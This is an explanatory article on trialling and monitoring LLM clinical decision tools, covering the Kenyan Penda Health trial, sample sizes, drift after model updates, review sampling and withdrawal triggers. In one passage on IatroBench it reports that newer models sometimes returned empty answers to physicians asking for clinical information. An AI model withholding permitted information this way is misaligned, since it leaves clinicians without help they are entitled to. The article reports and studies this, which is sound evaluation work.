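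A silent trial is much less useful for measuring rare misses. In three months, the clinic would receive about 1,250 messages, around 12 of them from people with a bleed. If the tool flagged all 12, its true miss rate could still be as high as 22%.

Hiding the output also creates an ethical problem when the tool flags a probable bleed and the nurse books a routine appointment. Before the trial starts, the clinic should appoint a clinician to review every such case within the hour and phone the nurse if the tool seems right. It should also decide what would end the trial early, such as one missed bleed in a patient whose message mentioned the sudden onset.

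Comparing outputs with clinicians' decisions measures only agreement. *Evaluation of two large language models for intensive care unit discharge decisions* (Turan, Baydemir and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT and Gemini with doctors deciding who could leave intensive care. If a model would have kept a patient the doctors discharged, follow-up can help show who was right, because the patient may soon have to return. But if the model would have discharged a patient the doctors kept, nobody can observe what would have happened after an earlier discharge.

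Silent running can't fully test a tool that asks questions. The headache tool might draft a question about how the pain began, but no patient would see it, so the tool would never get the answer. Testing this part of the tool requires letting people use it.

### Supervised pilots

In a supervised pilot, patients or clinicians use the tool while someone qualified watches. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes one at a primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments had a text chat with AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses, and their clinicians received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

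A physician watched each chat by screen sharing and had instructions to stop it if there was immediate concern about harm to the patient or others, significant distress related to the chat, or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked. No physician had to stop a chat, but by the 3/n rule the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. The patients were also fairly low-risk, because staff had ruled out emergencies and the study excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancy. And a chat could contain errors without meeting the criteria for stopping it, since the physicians also had instructions to correct any mistakes with the patient afterwards.

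AMIE's list of diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. The researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later, but the clinicians had received AMIE's list before making their own diagnoses. If the list influenced what they wrote, the 90% is too high. Evaluators who didn't know which plans were AMIE's found no significant difference in safety between AMIE's plans and the clinicians', but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show whether chatting with AMIE improved anyone's care.

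Pilots can also show whether clinicians keep using a tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week Nature Medicine study of SHAKED, a decision support system built on several LLMs. The study followed 1,138 patients in two units of an emergency department, one with the tool and one without. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. But use fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and the odds of a doctor opening the tool dropped by 28% with each additional hour on shift.

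A doctor with a 68% chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift would have about a 36% chance after four hours and a 13% chance after eight. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, which is plausible, but doctors may also have been busier later in the shift or had fewer new patients to assess. They used the tool more for radiology consultations, so they may have been choosing the cases where it helped.

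Length of stay was 4.9 hours in both units. With only one unit in each group, the study couldn't separate an effect of the tool from any other difference between the units.

Low use also makes a tool's effect harder to detect in a later trial. If a tool helps only when doctors open it, and they open it for 30% of patients, its average effect across all patients is 30% as large. A trial would then need about 11 times as many patients to detect it (1 ÷ 0.3²). A hospital can avoid paying for a trial that is unlikely to detect an effect by setting a minimum level of use that the pilot has to reach.

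### What Kenyan clinicians did with an LLM's advice

Some of the best evidence from routine care comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinicians' notes to GPT-4o and shows them the model's advice. In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get this advice.

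*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 encounters from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had used the tool. The review found 99% agreement with guidelines, but also actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. The physicians classed 37 of the 115 harmful outputs as major safety concerns and 78 as minor. Clinicians appeared to follow the harmful advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48, so it appeared in the final notes in 58% of these cases.

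The clinicians' first notes also contained a safety concern in 547 encounters (37%), most often an inappropriate medication. The LLM's advice led clinicians to remove the risk fully in 67 of these encounters and partly in 51, or 22% altogether. (The abstract describes all 118 as fully mitigated.) Agweyu and colleagues compare this 22% with the earlier 58% and conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice.

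That comparison is probably unfair to the clinicians. When the researchers audited the outputs classed as major concerns, they found that many were judgement calls. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. Changing nothing after such an output would count as following harmful advice, whereas changing nothing after good advice would count as ignoring it. Clinicians made no changes in 62% of all encounters, so this way of counting could easily raise the percentage of harmful advice recorded as followed and lower the percentage for good advice.

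There is stronger evidence that clinicians ignored good advice. In 362 encounters, the LLM gave helpful guidance but the clinician continued with the risky plan. The review had no comparison group, however, so it couldn't show whether the tool helped or harmed patients.

### The Kenyan randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in the same clinics between April and July 2025. The trial used a newer version of AI Consult, which checks the notes automatically and shows green for no issues, yellow for minor issues or red for critical concerns.

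The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with the tool and 51 without it. This is a cluster-randomised trial because each clinician's patients form a cluster that is assigned to the same group. Assigning patients individually would have mixed the groups, since clinicians would have used what they learned from the tool when treating patients assigned to care without it.

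The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in, and two family physicians independently judged each reported event.

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the LLM and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the LLM. The tool therefore looks slightly harmful in the crude figures but helpful after adjustment.

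### How adjustment can reverse a result

This can happen when the groups are spread unevenly between clinics with different failure rates. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

| | With the LLM | Without the LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 failed (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 failed (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 9 of 1,000 failed (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 failed (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 99 of 4,000 failed (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 failed (1.9%) |

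Within each clinic, the failure rate is a quarter lower with the LLM. The overall rate is higher with the LLM, however, because most of the LLM group attended the clinic where treatment fails more often. Adjusting for clinic removes this distortion by comparing patients within the same clinic.

The Kenyan groups were also spread unevenly across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the LLM and 401 saw one without it, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics where most patients were in the LLM group, such as Zimmerman, that would explain the reversal. The article reports each clinic's modelled effect but not its number of failures, so readers can't use it to check this explanation. The effects favoured the LLM at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these results aren't independent, because the statistical model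 pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The adjusted result is the better estimate, but it doesn't show a benefit. Its interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range of 13 fewer to one more. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but doesn't mention that the number of failures was higher with the tool.

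Missing patients add some uncertainty. The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the LLM group and 29 in the other group. These were only about 1% of all patients, but failures were so rare that a few dozen more could have changed the result. The analysis also left out 254 patients who saw more than one clinician. Needing a second clinician can mean the first consultation went badly, though the numbers were similar in the two groups (130 and 124).

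A future trial could avoid most of the imbalance by randomising clinicians within each clinic, so that about half of those at each clinic have the tool.

### Better notes, and benefits that take time

The trial did find better records. A panel of family physicians rated 2,000 sets of notes, and the odds of a better rating with the LLM were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. However, clinicians could copy the LLM's suggestions into the notes, so some of the improvement may be better writing rather than better care. The trial detected no difference in correct antibiotic use, incorrect malaria prescriptions or treatment of high blood pressure.

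Patients in the LLM group spent an average of 15 US cents less on antibiotics. Using the LLM cost 4 cents per patient, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the system.

Fourteen days may be too short to detect some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The tool's output prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and she heard a sound that led to the diagnosis of a congenital heart defect. If she had diagnosed a cold and sent him home, he might have seemed well two weeks later, and a trial like this one would have recorded no treatment failure.

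### The conclusion that the tool was safe

The trial's abstract concludes that LLM assistance "was safe". Part of the evidence is that reviewers judged none of the 33 serious adverse events (27 hospitalisations and six deaths) to be related to the tool. This is reassuring about obvious errors, such as a clinician prescribing a dangerous dose that the LLM suggested, but less so about omissions. If the tool shows a green light for a child with early meningitis, a reviewer may blame only the clinician for missing a difficult diagnosis.

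Comparing the groups avoids this problem, because nobody has to decide what caused each event. In the LLM group, 14 patients died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the other group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval of 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have prevented most of these events or nearly doubled their odds. In their discussion, Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a difference as evidence that the tool is as safe as ordinary care. A more accurate summary than "safe" would have been that the study found no sign of harm but could have missed a serious increase.

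Researchers can support a claim of safety with a non-inferiority trial, in which they choose the largest increase in harm they would accept and enrol enough patients to rule it out. In this trial, about 3.5 in every 1,000 patients died or went into hospital. Ruling out a 25% increase in that rate would take about 71,500 patients per group, even before allowing for clustering.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, including 1.1% in the worst category. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

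The panel judged 716 (71.6%) of these decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, so in at least 521 of the unjustified decisions they followed it partly or not at all. Since most of the advice was good, failing to act on it looks like a bigger problem here than following it uncritically. Some clinicians may have had good reasons that they didn't write down, such as how ill the patient looked.

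Reviewing red alerts can't reveal how often the tool showed green for a dangerous plan. Any similar trial would benefit from also reviewing a random sample of green lights.

### How many patients a trial needs

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That would be a very large effect for advice that clinicians often ignore. A fall from 2% to 1.5% would still prevent one failure in four, so a trial should ideally detect that too.

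The number of patients needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 10,800

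This assumes that patients are independent of one another. But patients of the same clinician share that clinician's habits, so the ninetieth adds less information than a patient of someone new. The within-clinician correlation, ρ, measures how alike they are. The trial has to grow by a factor called the design effect, where m is the number of patients per clinician:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

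With 90 patients per clinician and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1.89. The trial then needs about 40,800 patients (20,400 per group) and about 450 clinicians. The Kenyan trial had 103 clinicians and fewer than a quarter as many patients.

Adding patients can't fully compensate for having too few clinicians. However many patients they see, k clinicians provide no more information than k ÷ ρ independent patients. For 51 clinicians and a correlation (ρ) of 0.01, that is 5,100, less than half of the 10,800 needed for an 80% chance of detecting this effect. With the same clinicians, the Kenyan trial could not have reached that chance, however long it ran.

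Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave NPR a much larger figure, about 139,000 people. Michigan Public presents this as the number needed for treatment failures. But the trial's article says more than 100,000 patients would be needed for rare events such as hospitalisation and death, so Mateen may have meant those.

A trial can be much smaller if it measures a more common outcome. In the earlier review, 37% of clinicians' first notes contained a safety concern. Detecting a fall from 37% to 30% would take about 710 patients per group, or 1,340 with the same design effect. But patients don't necessarily do better when their notes improve, as the Kenyan trial's results show.

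The clinic with the headache tool couldn't run a trial of missed bleeds on its own. To detect a fall from 4% to 2% in the share of bleeds that nurses miss, it would need about 1,140 patients with a bleed in each group, which would take about 46 years at 50 bleeds a year. The clinic could join a trial with many other clinics, or it could study missed bleeds with simulated calls and run a local trial of common effects, such as needless trips to hospital.

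### A trial that measured time and satisfaction

Another large trial found clear improvements, but not in patients' health. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a report for the specialist. The researchers froze the chatbot, which ran on a small OpenAI model, before enrolling anyone. At two hospitals in western China in early 2025, they randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. The analysis included 2,069 patients.

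Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't, a reduction of 28.7%. Including the time specialists spent reading the reports, the reduction was about 24%. Patients spent an average of 3.5 minutes with PreA, so their total time increased.

The other two main outcomes were ratings. Patients who used PreA found it easier to communicate with the doctor than those who didn't (3.99 out of 5, against 3.44), but they knew which group they were in. Specialists rated the report's helpfulness at 3.69 for patients who had used PreA and 1.73 for those who hadn't. However, the report for patients who hadn't used PreA contained only their age and sex, so almost any medical history would have scored higher.

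These outcomes don't measure whether the specialist made the right diagnosis or the patient recovered. Saving a minute is valuable in a crowded hospital if nothing important gets lost, but this trial wasn't designed to test whether anything was.

Blinded experts rated the quality of PreA's diagnoses at 4.49 out of 5, against 2.49 for the specialists' notes. But they compared only cases where the two agreed or the specialist had left that part of the notes blank, and blank notes presumably scored badly. This excluded the disagreements, which made up 2.8% to 5.7% of cases depending on the part of the notes, and which are the cases most likely to contain a dangerous error by PreA.

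### When to stop a trial

Large trials usually have a data and safety monitoring board, a group of independent experts who look at the results as they come in. In Kenya, the board first reviewed the trial after 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending it. The researchers had to tell the board about every serious event within 48 hours of learning of it.

Such an early review can detect only very large problems. At the rates in this trial, the first 1,000 patients would have had about 20 treatment failures and three or four serious events. Reviewing the results more often helps, but it also increases the risk of a false alarm. If the board tests five times at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. The board might accept that risk when looking for harm, but it should require much stronger evidence before stopping early for benefit,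 because small trials that stop early tend to exaggerate the effect.

A trial can also end because continuing is unlikely to answer the question. The Kenyan researchers decided against extending theirs to study rare events after simulations showed how many patients they would need. A trial of the headache tool should also pause if the software fails in a way that could affect many patients, such as attaching messages to the wrong records, even if no one has been harmed yet.

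### What trial reports leave out

The number of trials is growing quickly. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found 73 randomised trials of generative AI for medical purposes published between 2022 and early April 2026. An earlier review had found only five trials of LLMs in health care by late 2024. Most of the 73 were small, with a median of 100 participants. If the failure rate is 20% without the tool, a trial with 50 patients per group has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the tool cuts that rate to about 3%.

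Ko and colleagues checked the reports against CONSORT-AI, the 2020 guideline for randomised trials of AI. Only 23.0% fully reported the version of the AI, and 36.5% fully reported its errors or explained why they hadn't analysed them. No report fully described how the researchers handled poor-quality input, such as an incomplete history. A report got credit for an item only if it answered every question under it, so some that failed the version item may have named the model without saying whether it changed during the trial.

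Only 12.2% of the reports cited CONSORT-AI, but following it would still leave gaps in reporting. The guideline predates modern chatbots and doesn't cover an LLM's system prompt, its temperature setting, or whether people used it through an app or an API. Researchers should report these details anyway, because each can change the LLM's answers.

The other guidelines cover earlier stages and special designs. TRIPOD-LLM is for studies that develop or evaluate LLMs, and Brodeur and colleagues also used it for their pilot. DECIDE-AI is for the first small studies of an AI tool in live care and covers how people use the tool. SPIRIT covers the protocol that researchers write before a trial, and CONSORT has an extension for cluster-randomised trials. Following a guideline makes a study easier to judge, but a badly designed trial can still report every item the guideline lists.

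The Kenyan trial followed CONSORT-AI and the cluster extension. The researchers also published the details that CONSORT-AI omits, namely the model version (the May 2025 release of GPT-4o), the temperature (0.1) and the full instructions. Another group of clinics could therefore repeat the trial with a newer model and the same instructions.

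## Monitoring after deployment and after model updates

A trial report describes a tool at one point in time. If a clinic uses the tool for years, the model, the instructions, the patients and the guidelines will change, and nurses may come to use the tool differently.

### What can change

A tool can become less accurate even if nobody modifies it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists causes including changes in patients, clinical practice, disease rates and coding systems. For the headache tool, an influenza season would bring many more headaches with fever. A new guideline could change which answers are correct. Patients might start writing their messages with a chatbot, which could add symptoms they don't have. Nurses might stop reading the drafted questions, or start using the tool for dizziness.

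The vendor may also change the prompt or the documents the tool retrieves. Even an instruction to keep answers short could make the tool stop asking how the pain began.

The company that supplies the LLM can change it too. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the model stays the same but the company changes its safety filters or default settings, from product drift, in which the company replaces or removes the model behind a name. It cites a study in which researchers queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large differences between the two dates in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it had updated them. The paper also cites a study that found largely consistent results from an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 on a different set of tasks, so a clinic has to test whether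 drift has occurred.

### Recording the version and rerunning fixed cases

The clinic's software should store each output with the date, the exact model version, the prompt version, the retrieved documents, the patient's message and the nurse's decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends a similar record so that staff can reconstruct what happened. If the clinic learns in November that the tool rated a bleed as routine in September, staff can find the other messages that the same version handled and phone the patients at risk.

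A company can change a model without renaming it, so the clinic could also send the tool the same 50 invented messages every night. A sudden jump in the number of changed decisions would suggest an unannounced update.

The clinic also needs a larger fixed set of cases with known answers, to rerun whenever the model, prompt or documents change. Suppose it has 200 such cases and gets these results:

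| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 172 | 8 |
| Old version wrong | 12 | 8 |

The new version is right in 184 cases and the old one in 180, but the new version gets eight cases wrong that the old one got right. If three of those eight are bleeds, the clinic should keep the old version despite its lower overall accuracy.

*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of decisions that change between versions:

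D = P(old decision ≠ new decision)

Here D is at least 20 out of 200, or 10%. *RADE* treats a change as a reason to inspect the case, since the new decision may be better. The measure also misses changes in the text around a decision. The tool might still suggest "appointment today" but no longer ask about the onset, so a clinician should read the full answers to the bleed cases.

Model updates can make previously correct answers wrong. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on a non-clinical task, judging whether documents were relevant to a search. With one prompt, switching from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 made 6.7% of Llama 3's correct judgements wrong. Switching back made 21.8% of Llama 3.1's correct judgements wrong, so reversing an update can also introduce errors.

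Clinics cannot easily predict which answers a model update will make wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared several possible warning signs, including the new model's confidence, and found that none worked best on every kind of task. A clinic therefore has to rerun its test cases after an update.

A fixed set of test cases becomes less useful over time. Guidelines change, so someone has to keep the answer key up to date. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) warns that the set no longer provides an independent test if the vendor adjusts the prompt until every case passes. *RADE* recommends testing each update on fresh cases as well as the fixed set.

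### How many outputs to review

A monthly review of randomly chosen outputs can show how the tool performs with current patients. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a sample of 100 will contain none 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a sample of 300 will contain none 5% of the time. Finding no harmful outputs in one month's sample of 100 is therefore very weak evidence that the tool is safe. Three such months can be combined into a sample of 300 only if nothing important changed during that time.

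These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every harmful output. If they recognise only half, a review of 300 outputs has a 22% chance of finding no harmful ones (0.995³⁰⁰). At two minutes per output, reviewing 300 a month would take ten hours.

Random review estimates the error rate but leaves most errors undiscovered. If a hospital generates 10,000 outputs a month and 1% are harmful, a random sample of 300 would contain about three of the 100 harmful outputs. Reviewers should therefore also read outputs that are more likely to be harmful. For the headache tool, they could review every case in which a message mentions sudden pain or the patient went to an emergency department within two weeks.

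The clinic should report the high-risk and random samples separately, or weight each by the number of messages it represents. Suppose the clinic receives 417 messages in a month. Reviewers read all 40 high-risk messages and find four harmful outputs, then read a random 100 of the other 377 and find one. Combining the samples without weighting gives 5 out of 140, or 3.6%. But the one harmful output in the random sample represents about 3.8 harmful outputs among the 377, so the estimate for the whole month is 7.8 out of 417, or 1.9%.

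Reviewers also need to see the patient's history. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) studied 15,555 health conversations donated by ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rated the safety of the answers. For 5,657 conversations, it rated them again with the health information the user had disclosed in earlier chats. About one in four conversations that had seemed low-risk now seemed high-risk. The exact share is uncertain because an LLM made both ratings, but a reviewer who doesn't know that a patient takes a blood thinner can't see why advice to take aspirin is dangerous.

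An LLM could review every output, but it might miss the most serious errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a pediatric decision support system in which LLM judges giving pass-or-fail grades passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. Results can also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. In an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which draft notes from consultations, the judge confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors under one set of instructions and 79.0% when only the instructions were changed.

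The judge may also change when its developer updates it. If it then flags fewer outputs, either the tool has improved or the judge has become more lenient. Rerunning the judge on a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases can help show which happened.

### Why overrides and complaints can mislead

An override is a clinician's decision to reject the tool's advice. Hospitals can count overrides cheaply, but a steady rate can hide a serious decline. Here is an invented example with 400 suggestions each month:

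| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong suggestions that nurses override | 20 | 20 |
| Right suggestions that nurses override | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong suggestions that nurses accept | 20 | 60 |

The override rate stays the same while the number of errors that get through triples, because the tool makes twice as many errors and the nurses catch a smaller share of them.

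Complaints have a different bias, since they may capture needless hospital trips more often than missed bleeds. Patients know when they have made a needless trip, but a patient whose bleed the tool missed may be too ill to complain or may not know that software influenced the nurse's decision. Publicity can also increase complaints even when the tool has not changed.

Clinicians' ratings are an incomplete measure of output quality. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a Stanford system that lets clinicians ask an LLM about a patient's record. Only about 5% of users rate its answers. For summaries of a patient's clinical history, 72.6% of ratings were positive, although a separate check found at least two unsupported claims in half of the sampled summaries. Many of those claims may have been unimportant, but users may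 approve a summary without noticing its errors.

Reports of harm and near misses (errors caught before they hurt a patient) are still worth collecting because they can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. A nurse who corrects a dangerous draft should be able to report it with one click that attaches the stored record. The clinic should use these reports to find problems and write new test cases, and use random review to estimate how common the problems are.

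### Outcomes that the tool has influenced

After launch, the tool helps decide which patients get investigated, so patients' outcomes don't solve these problems. As with the past cases discussed earlier, a bleed that nobody investigates may never appear in the records. The clinic is therefore least likely to hear about the bleeds that the tool rated as routine, and the tool will seem to catch a larger share of bleeds than it does.

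Successful treatment can also make a correct warning look like a false alarm. If a tool warns that a patient will develop sepsis and a doctor gives antibiotics in time, the sepsis may never appear in the record. A developer who retrained the model on such records could teach it to stop giving useful warnings.

The clinic can reduce the first problem by phoning a random sample of patients two weeks after a routine rating, as the Kenyan researchers did with the patients in their trial. To reduce the second, it needs comparable patients whose clinicians don't see the warnings, but withholding the warnings may be unethical if the tool is known to help.

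### When to restrict or withdraw the tool

The clinic should set its triggers before launch, when nobody has to defend a tool that the staff already rely on. It should also name someone with the authority to switch the tool off. For the headache tool, the triggers could be:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The model or prompt changes without notice | Hide the tool's suggestions until it passes the fixed cases |
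| An update misses a past bleed that the old version caught | Keep the old version |
| The number of harmful outputs in random review passes a set limit | Let the tool draft questions but not suggest urgency |
| A patient suffers serious harm after a faulty suggestion | Hide suggestions the same day and check similar messages |
| A serious fault recurs, or nobody can explain it | Withdraw the tool |

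When a clinic reviews a random sample of outputs each month, a simple limit on the number of harmful ones is slow to detect a decline in the model's performance. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a sample of 300 would contain about three. An alarm set at seven or more would go off falsely in about 3% of months, but if the rate doubled to 2%, it would have only a 39% chance of going off in any one month.

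A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small excesses from month to month. Each month, the clinic adds the number of harmful outputs to a running total and subtracts 4.3, a value between the three expected at a 1% rate and the six expected at 2%. If the total falls below zero, the clinic resets it to zero. Monthly counts of 3, 5, 6, 6 and 6 would never reach the monthly limit of seven, but they would bring the running total to 5.8. With an alarm threshold of 5, false alarms would average at least 32 months apart. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using CUSUM charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an LLM judge.

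Switching a tool off can also be dangerous if it has become part of the clinic's safeguards, so the clinic has to check that its nurses can handle every message without it. The clinic can't count on returning to an old version, because the LLM's supplier may have retired that version.

### What hospitals do

Stanford's programme is one of the best documented. Stanford's ChatEHR became available to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers in September 2025. It also runs seven automated tasks with fixed instructions, such as finding patients who may be suitable for hospice care. For each new task, staff keep a set of cases labelled by clinicians and rerun them whenever a company updates or retires the LLM. They also periodically re-extract some of the test patients' records to check whether the data reaching the LLM has changed.

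No fixed test set could cover everything clinicians might ask Stanford's chat tool, so Shah and colleagues had an LLM check a 10% sample of conversations from September to December 2025. The 719 summaries in the sample contained an average of 0.73 claims with no support in the source text and 1.60 that contradicted it, compared with 0.74 and 1.75 in a July pilot. These averages don't show how many of the errors could have harmed someone, but they give Stanford an error estimate from everyday use that it can track over time.

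Other hospitals appear to do much less. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None of the studies reported a formal system for continuing clinician oversight, though nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. That conclusion is too strong, because a hospital may have a system that its study didn't mention, and 12 studies are too few to describe hospitals in general.

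Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of surveyed US hospitals used FDA-cleared imaging AI in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* found that, among China's top 100 hospitals, those using DeepSeek's LLMs evaluated and reported the models' performance and risks poorly. The scoping review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that the strongest evidence on live monitoring came from a few studies, mostly in wealthy countries and weighted towards radiology.

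Some vendors have also neglected monitoring. In 2026, Australia's medical device regulator announced compliance action against suppliers of some AI scribes after a year-long review. The regulator had found inadequate monitoring, a lack of transparency and products that had expanded beyond their original purpose, according to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026).

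The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them were recalled, 182 times in total, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Very few of these devices, if any, used an LLM to give medical advice, but the timing suggests that hospitals should monitor a new tool most closely in its first year.

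### Old evidence and new models

The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o and enrolled patients from April to July 2025. A journal accepted the article in June 2026. Since enrolment ended, OpenAI has released GPT-5 and several later models, including GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A clinic buying a tool built on one of these models can't assume it will perform as GPT-4o did.

Developers can reasonably argue that old results make current models look worse than they are. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, clinicians found potentially life-threatening recommendations in 38.8% of their assessments of GPT-3.5, compared with 16.3% for GPT-4. Anyone who judged GPT-4 by GPT-3.5's results would have overestimated this danger more than twofold, although each figure comes from only seven cases. *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines* also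 found that newer models followed guidelines for an aggressive thyroid cancer better than older ones.

A newer version can fail in new ways, and more recent comparisons show less consistent improvement. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reran the vignettes from the ChatGPT Health study with the original prompts. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 81.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 80.8%, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health, a range of about one vignette in 60. When patients' messages sounded natural and the models answered freely, GPT-5.4 scored 81.7% and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 74.2%, so the size of the improvement depends on the format.

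*HelpBench* (2026), which tests advice on privacy, safety and security rather than medicine, found that scores mostly changed by −3% to +2% from one model version to the next. Qwen, the exception, gained 16%. In the oncology benchmark described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

An update can also change how a model fails. *IatroBench* (2026) compared the clinical information that models gave to people who presented themselves as patients or as physicians. GPT-4o did worse with patients, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did worse with physicians because they sometimes returned empty answers. The tests of different versions were small, but they show why it isn't enough to rerun only the cases that an old model failed.

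Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of health conversations rated high-risk rose in all four countries with each successive model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. With GPT-5.2, it fell in India and Nigeria. The pattern remained after adjusting for country and question type, and also appeared among people who had used consecutive models.

The rise in high-risk conversations doesn't establish that the newer models gave worse answers. People may have asked riskier questions as they came to trust ChatGPT. Each conversation was also rated by its worst answer, so longer conversations were more likely to count as high-risk. If every answer had a 2% chance of a high-risk rating, about 10% of conversations with five answers would count as high-risk, compared with about 26% of those with 15 answers. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may hold longer conversations,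 which could explain part of the rise.

Studies of older models are more useful for choosing what to test than for predicting a new model's error rate. For example, a better model won't necessarily fix the Kenyan clinicians' failure to act on good advice. A clinic that upgrades should therefore check both what the new version recommends and how its nurses respond.

Waiting for a full trial of every version would also cause harm if the new version is better. If an update would cut harmful outputs from 2% to 1%, delaying it six months at 5,000 messages a year would result in 25 additional harmful outputs. A clinic can move faster by first testing the new version on its fixed cases, including past bleeds, and then running it silently beside the old one for a month. If the two disagree on 10% of the month's 417 messages, a clinician needs to read only about 42 to see which version gives safer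 advice. The clinic can then give the new version to a randomly chosen half of its nurses, and extend it to the rest if a review of randomly selected outputs finds no increase in harmful ones.
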